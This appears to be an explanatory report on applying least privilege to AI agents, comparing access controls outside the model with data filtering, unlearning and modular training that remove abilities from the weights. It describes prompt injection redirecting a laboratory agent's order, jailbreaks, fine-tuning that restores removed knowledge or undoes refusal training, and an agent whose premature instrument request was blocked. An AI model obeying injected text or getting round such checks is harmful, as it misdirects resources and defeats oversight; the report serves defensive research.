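# Least privilege for AI systems: removing abilities from model weights compared with restricting access from outside

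## What least privilege means for an AI system

Least privilege is the computer security rule that every program and user should have only the rights their task requires. A calendar program needs the calendar file and perhaps the network, but not the payroll records, so it should be unable to open those. The standard statement of the rule is in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists it among eight design principles for protecting stored information. For an AI system, the rule can mean either making the model itself unable to do certain things or leaving the model unchanged and limiting what it can access.

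Saltzer and Schroeder started from the fact that nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. A protection mechanism has to prevent every unauthorised act, including those its designers never thought of, and penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems had all found ways in. Least privilege limits the damage from remaining flaws, because a program that fails or is compromised can harm only what it had access to. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, since fewer programs held the misused right. Another principle on their list, fail-safe defaults, denies access unless designers have explicitly allowed it. They preferred this because a mistake in a list of permissions usually locks out someone who should have access and who then complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets someone in and can go unnoticed for a long time.

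Hernandez's 2025 MIT thesis, *On Passive-Scoping as a method for Large Language Model Robustness to Jailbreaks*, applies the same reasoning to AI. Hernandez observes that developers mostly restrict the attacks and unwanted behaviours they already know about, and that they cannot anticipate them all. Hernandez proposes that developers specify what a system should keep and restrict the rest by default. The analogy with 1975 is weaker in one respect, because an administrator can list the files on a computer and who may open each one, but nobody can list everything a large model can do.

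### Models, agents and a laboratory

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers set by training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the parameters that represent how strongly the nodes of a neural network connect to one another. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model learns patterns from an enormous body of data. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on additional data to fit it to a particular task or make it more useful in general. Whatever the model has learned about virology or Spanish grammar is stored somewhere in the weights, but not in a separate file or folder, which is much of the reason it is difficult to remove.

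A language model by itself turns text into more text. An agent is a system that lets a model act through tool calls. The surrounding software lists the available tools in the model's input, and the model writes a request in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs. The software reads the request, runs the tool, and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next step. Every effect the agent has on a database or an instrument therefore passes through code outside the model, which can block it.

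Suppose a biomedical laboratory runs an agent of this sort that reads published papers, queries a database of the laboratory's samples, and orders supplies. The model receives both the staff's instructions and the papers as text, and it can mix them up. If a paper's supplementary file tells the reader to send the next order to a different address, the model may comply. This is called prompt injection, in which a model mistakes text in the material it reads for an instruction.

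The laboratory agent is imaginary, but similar agents exist. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) describes an agent that submits experimental protocols, operates laboratory devices directly and has read-only access to the laboratory's database. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues in Toronto used an agent in a real chemistry campaign, connecting it to an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. The agent searches the literature, reads experiment records and chooses which samples to measure next. During 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher, it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

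### Ability, permission and authority

AI and security researchers use the word "capability" differently. In AI, it means something a model can do. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, define it informally as being able to perform a particular type of task. In security, the word is older and refers to a token. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines it as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may access the object named in it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, stress that the token both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. "We removed the agent's capabilities" could therefore mean retraining the model for months or deleting a password.

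To avoid confusion, this report uses *ability* for something a model can do because of what its weights contain, and *object capability* for the security token. Two further terms, permission and authority, describe what a program can do to the world around it, and they differ in ways that matter a great deal for agents.

In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro distinguished permission from authority. *Permission* is a direct right to use a resource. *Authority* is everything a program can bring about, directly or through other programs that act on its requests. In their example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file, although no list of permissions shows it. Similarly, the laboratory agent has no permission to touch the bank account, but if the purchasing service pays for whatever the agent orders,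 the agent has authority to spend. The agent in *From Prompts to Protocols* is probably another case. It cannot write to the database, but the tasks it submits presumably leave records there.

Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle calls for least permission or least authority, and they consider the difference enormous. An agent's permissions cover what it can do directly, while its authority also includes what it can cause other services to do. Authority is the better reading for limiting damage, because a bad purchase does the same harm whether the agent pays for it directly or through another service. Authority is also harder to check than a list of permissions, because someone has to follow each request to the service that receives it and find out what that service will do. Miller and Shapiro's standard example of excess authority is a game of Solitaire,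 which on an ordinary computer runs with all of its user's authority and could search the user's email for secrets to sell without breaking any of the system's rules. Such authority is ambient, meaning that a program gets it from whoever runs it. An agent with ambient authority can easily be turned into a confused deputy, a program led to use its own rights for someone who lacks them.

None of this vocabulary covers knowledge. Miller and Shapiro write that access to plain data is "knowledge limited rather than permission limited". If Alice can work out which number she wants, whether it is 3 or someone's private key, she has it, and no access rule applies. A model that learned a hazardous laboratory technique in pretraining likewise holds no permission for it that could be withdrawn.

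To apply least privilege to the model itself, researchers had to decide what "access" means there. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, define privilege as the set of internal computations that a model can reach while it processes a request, so lowering the privilege shrinks that set. Roland and colleagues instead define it by the types of task that a given deployment should be able to perform. Their definition is closer to what a laboratory manager would want to specify, while the one in *No More, No Less* is closer to a setting that an engineer can adjust. However, only testing can show which abilities a model has lost when the set of reachable computations shrinks.

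### Three kinds of restriction

*Weight-level scoping* changes what a model's weights contain or which of them run, while *external restriction* puts checks between the model and the world. Users of commercial chatbots mostly encounter two other kinds of safeguard, refusal training and classifiers. In refusal training, developers fine-tune a model to decline certain requests. Classifiers are programs that read requests or answers and block any that look harmful.

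*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, divides safeguards in much the same way. It puts data filtering and unlearning under "capability limitation". Under "access control" it puts model permissions, sandboxing (running a system where it cannot affect much), and rules about who may use a model. Refusal training and classifiers each have their own group. A fifth group covers help for outside defenders and does not restrict the model.

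Refusal training and classifiers try to block the use of an ability without removing it from the model. According to the Forum, current safety training changes a model's surface behaviour but not its underlying abilities, and fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it. Users can also get around it with a jailbreak, a prompt that rephrases the request, splits it into innocent-looking steps or hides it in another context. Roland and colleagues and Rauba and colleagues make the same criticism, but both groups are proposing alternatives. The criticism carries more weight from the Forum because its members depend on these safeguards. The Forum also reports that methods for limiting abilities were still uncertain in 2025, so developers leaned on protections they could implement and assess more reliably.

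A classifier and an external restriction may both be code that runs outside the model, but they check different things. A classifier estimates from the content whether something harmful is going on, and clever wording can fool it. An enforcement layer, the code that decides whether a proposed action goes ahead, checks whether the agent has permission to take that action, without having to guess anyone's intentions.

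The Toronto system uses the second kind of check. Before a measurement can run, software confirms that nobody has pressed the emergency stop, that a researcher has enabled execution, and that the request falls within limits a researcher approved beforehand, including limits on the instrument method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the samples allowed. Early in the campaign, the agent requested an injection before a researcher had enabled execution, and the software blocked it regardless of the reason the agent gave.

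The same campaign also exposed a gap. About 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20 injections, the researcher raised it to 30 so that every sample could be measured. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the campaign record, bypassing the approval process. No attacker was involved and the change did no harm, but Liu and colleagues rightly list the gap as a limitation of the architecture, because a limit protects only as well as the controls on who can edit it.

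### What the rule would demand of the laboratory agent

The access restrictions are fairly easy to write down. The agent may read papers from the libraries the laboratory subscribes to. It may query sample records for the current project but may not alter them or see donors' names. It may order catalogue items from approved suppliers, up to a spending limit, for delivery to the laboratory's address. Miller and colleagues add that least privilege also means giving each right to as few parties as possible. The copy of the agent that reads papers should then have no permission to order anything, and a separate copy that never sees a paper should place the orders.

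Deciding what the agent needs to know is much harder. It has to understand biomedical papers, recognise reagents and fill in a purchase form. It doesn't need to know how to make a pathogen spread more easily or how to break into a supplier's website. But a lot of knowledge falls between these extremes because it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Roland and colleagues point out that the knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines overlaps with that needed to develop biological weapons, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that removing everything with a possible harmful use would severely degrade a model for legitimate science. The right set of abilities also depends on who is using the model, since a cancer laboratory could probably do without most virology but a vaccine laboratory could not. Roland and colleagues therefore want one model to support several *ability profiles* (they call them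 "capability profiles"), each a set of abilities switched on for one user or deployment.

How much each side matters depends on the harm. One harm is dangerous advice, such as an agent explaining to a user how to grow a hazardous bacterium. Rauba and colleagues open with a 2024 red-team study, in which researchers probed a model for misuse and it gave simple instructions for cultivating the bacterium that causes plague. The harm is in the text of the answer, which the agent can produce without a tool call, so limits on the database and the purchasing service do nothing to prevent it. Unless the laboratory cuts off the conversation, it has to rely on the model refusing or lacking the ability.

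A misdirected order is the reverse case. Suppose a sentence injected into a paper causes an agent to change the delivery address on a routine purchase of antibodies, sending several thousand dollars' worth of stock to a stranger. The only ability involved is filling in a form, which the agent needs to do its job. Removing all virology knowledge from the weights would not prevent this, but a purchasing service that delivers only to the laboratory's address would.

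Some harms require both ability and access. Someone with no training might use the agent to plan dangerous work and also to obtain the materials for it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that making a chemical agent or engineering a pathogen used to require years of specialised training, access to monitored ingredients, and unwritten knowledge of how to troubleshoot delicate procedures. AI scientists connected to automated laboratories may let untrusted people get past all of these barriers. Removing either the ability or the access is in principle enough to stop the laboratory agent from completing such a project, but the missing half can come from elsewhere. A user who gets only advice from the agent may have their own supplier. A model without the relevant knowledge may find it in what it reads, and the Forum cautions that anyone can get around a removed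 ability by putting the knowledge back into the text the model is working from. Because the laboratory agent reads papers as part of its work, restricting which papers it may open also partly restricts what it is able to do.

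## Removing a named ability from the weights

Suppose the laboratory wants a model that understands biology but doesn't know how to make a pathogen spread more easily. Its developer can use *data filtering*, which leaves material on that subject out of the training data so that the model never learns it, or *unlearning*, which is further training meant to remove an ability the model already has. The developer then has to check whether the method worked, which has proved harder than it sounds.

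### What counts as removal

A model can get a question about the subject wrong either because its weights don't contain the answer or because later training has stopped it from giving an answer they do contain. The score can be the same in both cases, so counting wrong answers isn't enough to show that the knowledge has been removed.

A better check is to try to bring the ability back with prompts or further training, which researchers call *elicitation*. The tester fine-tunes the treated model on text about the subject and records how much text and computation it needs before it performs well again. Any model can learn virology from enough virology papers, so the tester also fine-tunes a comparison model that never had the ability. Needing about the same amount is good evidence of removal, but if the treated model needs far less, much of the ability was probably still in the weights.

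Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a stricter definition. If unlearning has fully removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 rather than 1949, the resulting weights should look the same as if the true answer had been 1949. Formally, removal requires *I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0, where *Y* is the answer, *θ* is the weights before unlearning, *U* is the unlearning process, and *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Because the founding date can't be varied to measure this directly, Deeb and Roger estimate the mutual information by fine-tuning.

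Any estimate of how much ability has been removed depends on how hard the tester tries to restore it. Roland and colleagues fine-tune every model on the same 512 passages, about half a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and measure how much ability returns. They warn that someone with far more data or computing power should expect partial recovery even from a model that was never trained on the subject. Anyone who claims to have removed an ability should therefore report how much fine-tuning the removal survived.

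*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a weaker standard, counting an ability as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even if light fine-tuning can restore some of it. That may be enough for a model that stays on a company's servers, where users can send it text but cannot alter it, but not for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train further. Even for a model on a company's servers, nobody can try every prompt to confirm that it meets the standard.

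*Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning". It also says that tests should compare the altered model with one retrained without the material, and should cover abilities derived from the material as well as recall of it. A model that can no longer recite a virology protocol might still be able to design one.

*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) checked whether tests can detect knowledge that remains after unlearning, using models whose contents were known in advance. Kaleem taught small language models the birth cities of invented people and kept a comparison model that never learned them. In some of the trained models, Kaleem applied unlearning only to the upper layers and froze the lower ones, so the facts were certain to remain. When asked where people were born, these models gave the right city about as rarely as the comparison model. On a scale where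 0.5 means a test separates two models no better than chance and 1 means it separates them perfectly, ordinary questions scored between 0.51 and 0.58. A test that fine-tuned the models on half of the people and questioned them about the other half scored between 0.65 and 0.80.

### Unlearning after training

Much of the work on removing hazardous knowledge uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, released in 2024. It consists of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Experts wrote them to cover knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge but fairly harmless itself, so that researchers could publish the test.

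The paper that introduced the benchmark also introduced an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It needs a "forget" set of texts on the unwanted subject and a "retain" set of other texts. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which later layers use to predict the next word. RMU trains the model so that forget texts produce activations close to a random direction, while retain texts produce nearly the same activations as before. The later layers then receive little usable information when a question is about the unwanted subject. A simpler method, gradient difference, runs ordinary training on the retain set and reverses it on the forget set, making the model worse at predicting the forget texts.

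Both methods lower test scores. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in agents, points out that methods that edit the weights rely on the assumption that a question-and-answer test is enough to reveal leftover knowledge. Deeb and Roger had already shown why that assumption is unsafe. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and split them into five groups of 157 questions. After applying unlearning to all five, they fine-tuned the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Since the four groups could not teach the model the answers in the fifth, any answers it recovered must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

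Working mainly with the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned on the four groups and recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for facts learned in pretraining, whether the unlearning method was RMU, gradient difference, or training the model on wrong answers. Fine-tuning still restored much of the supposedly removed material when they unlearned so aggressively that the model's accuracy on unrelated questions collapsed, so the need to preserve the rest of the model does not fully explain why the methods failed.

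The one exception was a set of random birthdays that the researchers first taught the model by fine-tuning and then removed. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers held recovery of these below 35%. Facts added late seem easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining, which are the ones that matter for safety. Kaleem's invented people were also added late, so unlearning should have looked effective there.

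Kaleem applied two unlearning methods, RMU and negative preference optimisation, and examined the results with a *probe*, a simple classifier that tries to read an answer from a model's activations. The probe did no better on the unlearned models than on a model that had never been taught the facts, which suggested that the facts were gone. Yet fine-tuning on the facts about half of the people brought back the facts about the other half much faster than it taught them to the never-taught model. The probe had correctly detected facts that Kaleem had deliberately hidden in frozen layers, but its finding nothing after a real unlearning method did not show that the facts had been removed.

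Kaleem also found a warning sign that takes less work to check. A model never trained on facts about a person should have no tendency to rank that person's true birth city below the alternatives. Every unlearned model gave the true city a much lower probability than the never-taught model did. Some of this drop came from general damage to the model, but some was specific to the forgotten people. The test needs only answer probabilities from the unlearned model, but it also requires a comparison model that never learned the facts, which few developers will have at full scale. Kaleem's models had at most 596 million parameters, and each fact was a single word.

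Poor recovery under Deeb and Roger's method doesn't prove removal, because each fact might be hidden in a different part of the model, so that uncovering some would not uncover the rest. The method also works only for separate facts. The ability to write computer code, for example, is hard to divide into independent pieces to test whether practising some revives the others.

### Leaving the subject out of the training data

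Data filtering changes the comparison, because a model trained on perfectly filtered data is itself the model that never had the ability. The remaining uncertainties are how much the filter missed and how quickly a model without the ability can learn it.

In the largest open experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter had two stages. First, a program searched the training data for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier then screened the rest and removed those it classed as hazardous. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation used for training. The group preferred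 removing too much to removing too little, so for the main phase of pretraining they skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list caught, or 8.42% of the total.

A model can score 46% on the biology part of WMDP by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made one version without the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and another that hid the competing options from the model. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. The group saw no loss on tests unrelated to biology.

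The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, trains small additions to the network to scramble its processing of harmful material. It failed quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning didn't change the filtered models, presumably because they had no suppressed knowledge to uncover.

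This barrier is modest in absolute terms. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think an attacker would have more trouble assembling good training text, because building WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 and truly hazardous material should be harder to collect. That is plausible, but they did not test how much material an attacker would need.

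Anthropic's experiment, reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), had more modest results. The researchers compared six ways of spotting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained models on filtered data and on the same number of unfiltered documents. With the best filter, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The researchers found no significant loss in general knowledge, prose, code, or ordinary chemistry and biology. However, the unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the test could not have shown a large effect, and the researchers left for future work the question of whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

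Chen and colleagues compared classifiers for filtering hazardous documents out of training data. The one that did best on sample documents was a large model following written instructions about what to flag. It was too expensive to run on everything, so they used it to recheck documents flagged by a smaller classifier. The combination slightly *increased* the trained model's score on hazardous questions. They suspect that the sample documents, which language models had written, did not resemble real web pages closely enough. A developer therefore can't judge a filter by its accuracy on samples, and has to train a model on the filtered data to see what it learns.

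Another weakness of filters that accept or reject whole documents is that a single document often contains both useful and unwanted passages. The language model GPT-2 learned some basic French because a few of its English training documents contained French phrases. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite this as a reason to filter individual tokens. Using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, they trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version of the filter, they let the model read medical tokens but did not train it to predict them. In the stronger version, they replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

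With the stronger version, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Models filtered either way scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. But when Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in labelling errors made the filter much less effective. Filtering more aggressively can compensate, but it removes more useful text.

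### How much better is filtering than unlearning?

Three groups compared filtered models and RMU models by fine-tuning both. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. The model needed 13 million tokens of biology to return to normal after RMU, and 85 million after filtering. For Rathi and Radford's largest models, recovery took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as many after the stronger form of token filtering.

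The third comparison is less favorable to filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine, and their filtered model with about a billion parameters needed only 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to predict the text of such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. That is about one three-thousandth of the fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A model can probably get part of the way to predicting medical papers well by picking up their style and vocabulary, without learning much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to specific questions, and used larger models. The token counts are useful for comparing methods within a study, but of little use for comparisons across studies.

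Glarou and Jaggi then combined filtering with something close to unlearning. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in reverse on some of the medical documents the filter had removed, making the model slightly worse at predicting them. The resulting model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, over 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Applying RMU to a filtered model after training raised the requirement to only 0.15 million, so the timing of the suppression evidently matters a lot. But on medical exam questions, the new method's lead over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest fine-tuning runs, so the factor of 20 probably overstates the practical gain.

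It is not yet clear how well filtering will work in much larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need a smaller fraction of their pretraining computation to recover a filtered ability through fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the total computation needed for recovery rises with model size. It tested models of 35 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on protein sequences that excluded viral ones. Both findings can be true if the computation needed for recovery grows more slowly than the computation used for pretraining. All of these models are small compared with commercial systems.

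### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh network

Filtering has to happen before pretraining and requires labeling an enormous amount of text. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to get similar protection after pretraining. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers already use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their models.

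The group first ran an experiment that shows why good behaviour is weak evidence of removal. They trained one model on English and Korean, and a second on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text. Judged by its behaviour, the bilingual model had lost its Korean, but when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, it relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, which indicates that the copying had transferred the behaviour without the hidden knowledge.

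Their method follows from this. First the developer applies ordinary unlearning, which suppresses the ability. Next comes deliberate damage to a copy of the model, by shrinking its weights and adding random noise:

*θ*(damaged) = (1 − *α*) *θ*(suppressed) + *αβN*

Here *N* is the noise, *β* sets its scale, and *α* sets how much of the old network to destroy, from none at 0 to all at 1. Finally, the damaged copy learns to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs until its useful abilities return. More damage makes the removed ability harder to recover, but the repair takes longer.

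At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. Producing it took 60% to 80% as much computation as that retraining, in addition to the computation used to train the original model, and required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. A developer who already planned to distil the model would need little extra computation.

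These figures come from small models that had to forget Korean, or multiplication and division. On WMDP, Lee and colleagues used Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and damaged it less. Relearning slowed in every case, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a broad knowledge test, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They blame the short repair phase, which used text amounting to 0.015% of the original training data. They may be right, but nobody has yet shown that the method matches filtering on hazardous knowledge in a realistic model.

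### When wanted and unwanted abilities share knowledge

All of these methods require a boundary between the abilities to remove and those to keep. Often there is no clean boundary because the wanted and unwanted abilities rely on the same knowledge, which researchers call entanglement.

One problem is that filters are inaccurate. Shilov and colleagues note that O'Brien's classifier for hazardous biology can catch 98% of its targets, but at that setting only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Better classifiers and token filtering should help, since they can separate a dangerous paragraph from a harmless one on the same page.

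Filtering training data can't help when the same paragraph is useful for both vaccine and weapons work, because a model either learns it or doesn't. Rathi and Radford concede that filtering is hard to get right for such material. They suggest that a developer could offer a filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to trusted users, making the second by training the filtered model on the missing material instead of starting again. Roland and colleagues pursue the same aim within a single model by using removable modules.

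Removing knowledge of one subject also worsens performance on related subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medicine raised the error on medical questions by 1.27 and on biology questions by 0.44, in their units. Adding suppression during training raised them by 4.09 and 0.59. Suppression did more harm to biology, but much less relative to the harm to medicine. They also found that general knowledge declined far less than biology knowledge.

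A developer might respond by removing related subjects too, so that the model cannot use them to rebuild the missing one. Shilov and colleagues tried this by removing Wikipedia's articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment in addition to biology. The model then needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, compared with 85 million when they had removed biology alone. By this measure, removing the three extra subjects increased resistance by about 8%, which seems too little to justify the loss for a laboratory that needs its agent to know chemistry.

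### What a filtered model can still do

Filtering works best on specific knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, and seems to have little effect on general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues studied another group's models, which had been trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and found that the filtering did not consistently make them harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. They suggest that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique, but can be abusive or go along with a harmful request without any particular facts.

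The most serious gap, which the Frontier Model Forum warned of, is that a prompt can supply the missing knowledge. To measure it, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial for one who had it. With the abstract in the prompt, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well.

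Circuit breaking did better on this test. Models with it often failed to answer even when the prompt included the abstract. Combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection, but every combination failed against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the paper without the model's help, so the model may add little. This is a fair point about the questions they used, which required only looking up an answer. It is weaker for harder work, such as adapting an unfamiliar procedure or finding out why it failed, where a capable model might get much more from a paper than an untrained reader. Rathi and Radford raise a similar concern, that sufficiently capable models might learn a missing subject from a few examples in the prompt. They add that such a model would have to reason at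 length about the subject, which would give classifiers more text from which to detect this.

The same weakness can be useful when a model stays on its developer's servers. The developer could train the model without the hazardous subject, keep the relevant papers in a separate database, and open that database only to users with a legitimate need. A vaccine laboratory, for example, would then get the virology it needs, and the developer could withdraw that access.

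## Building a model whose abilities can be switched off

Data filtering produces one model with one fixed set of abilities, so a developer who wants to serve both the vaccine laboratory and the cancer laboratory has to train two models from scratch. Each further set of abilities takes another full training run. A developer who wants to grant or withhold four sensitive subjects independently would need up to 2⁴ = 16 runs. For the largest models, even a second run would cost too much, according to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*.

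A cheaper plan is to train one model and keep its knowledge of each sensitive subject in a separate, removable part. Ordinary training doesn't separate subjects, and unlearning afterwards is difficult wherever unwanted knowledge and harmless skills share the same weights, according to *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026). The separation therefore probably has to happen during training.

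### Gradient routing

During training, a model predicts the next token of a text, over and over, a very large number of times. Each time, the training software computes the *loss*, a number that is higher when the prediction is worse. It then works backwards through the network to find the *gradient*, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss, and it adjusts the weights slightly. Normally every text can change every weight, so knowledge of virology ends up scattered through the network.

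Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, altered only the backward half of this cycle. Their method multiplies the gradient at chosen points by a number that depends on the text:

∂*L*/∂*v* = Σ *α*(*v*, *u*) × ∂*L*/∂*u* × ∂*u*/∂*v*

*L* is the loss, *v* is the output of one part of the network, and the sum runs over every part *u* that receives that output directly. If every *α* is 1, this is ordinary training. Setting an *α* to 0 for virology texts stops them from changing weights through that connection, although the model still uses those weights to make its prediction. A developer controls which part of the network learns from which text by choosing which *α* values to set to 0.

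A developer whose labels are good enough to route virology texts could instead leave those texts out of training. Cloud and colleagues argue for routing because labels always miss some texts, and routing can still catch part of what the labels miss. In one experiment, they routed a single word, "California", to one of the numbers that each layer of a 303-million-parameter model passes to the next. After training, the words most closely tied to that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

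This effect is called *absorption*. Training on labelled texts creates features in the chosen part of the network, and these features also help predict related unlabelled texts. Because those predictions are already fairly good, the unlabelled texts put little pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

Their largest test showed how rough the early method was. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers, and then deleted those neurons. The deletion did at least as much damage on ordinary web text, where the loss rose by 1.94, as on text about hazardous biology, where it rose by 1.69. The intended difference appeared only after the researchers repaired the model with a short training run on ordinary text. After they also fine-tuned it on two biology documents, its loss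 was still 0.18 above the original on biology, but only 0.03 above on ordinary text.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a cleaner version, selective gradient masking. In every layer, they reserve 64 of 4,096 neurons and one of 32 attention heads (which bring in information from elsewhere in the text) for the unwanted subject, here biology. When the model trains on a text labelled as biology, the software computes the gradient for all weights but applies it only to the reserved ones. For some texts that are clearly not about biology, it temporarily sets the reserved weights to zero, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. All other texts train the whole network normally. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

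The original version of gradient routing cut off the backward pass partway, which also disturbed learning elsewhere in the network. Selective gradient masking completes the backward pass and then discards the unwanted updates.

The main experiment is the one on Wikipedia, where the group also tested filtering and RMU. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, and biology articles made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens. Each article had only one label, so some biology remained in articles filed under other subjects. The group reported its results as a compute penalty, meaning how much less training an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. The aim was a high penalty for biology and a low one for all other subjects.

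| Test text | Selective gradient masking | Filtering out biology | Filtering out biology and related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

Selective gradient masking removed slightly more biology than either filter and kept more medicine and chemistry than the broad filter did. Its penalty on general knowledge was 5% compared with the ordinary model, but about 14% compared with the narrow filter. The filtered models did better than the ordinary model on general knowledge because they were trained on more general text within the same training budget.

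Removal also held up under fine-tuning. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology to return to normal, as many as after the broad filter and seven times as many as after RMU. Part of that resistance came from the model being slightly worse overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general knowledge, it held up about as well as the model trained on narrowly filtered data.

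To test how well the method tolerates labelling errors, they trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the remaining weights. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the reserved weights, which is direct evidence for absorption. However, Spanish is much easier to tell from English than hazardous biology is from the rest of biology, and the labels were missing at random.

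The method worked poorly as a switch because the Wikipedia model was still bad at biology with the reserved weights left on. An ordinary model could have matched it with 85% less training, a penalty large enough that a vaccine laboratory would have little use for it. When the researchers enlarged the reserved part and let biology texts update some shared weights as well, the penalty fell to 30% with the reserved weights on. Removal became somewhat weaker, with a penalty of 88% when the reserved weights were off.

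### How GRAM works

Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) for switching from the start. Each layer of a standard language model contains a large block of neurons that seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. GRAM keeps this block as the *core* and adds a small module beside it for each sensitive subject. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are on:

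*h*(out) = *m*₁*E*₁(*h*(in)) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*(in)) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*(in))

*h*(in) is the list of numbers entering the layer, *E*₁ is the core, and the other *E*s are the modules. Each *m* is a switch set to 1 or 0, except that *m*₁ is always 1. A module whose switch is 0 adds nothing to the output, so switching it off has the same effect as deleting its weights. The developer sets the switches for each deployment, and a user's prompt cannot change them.

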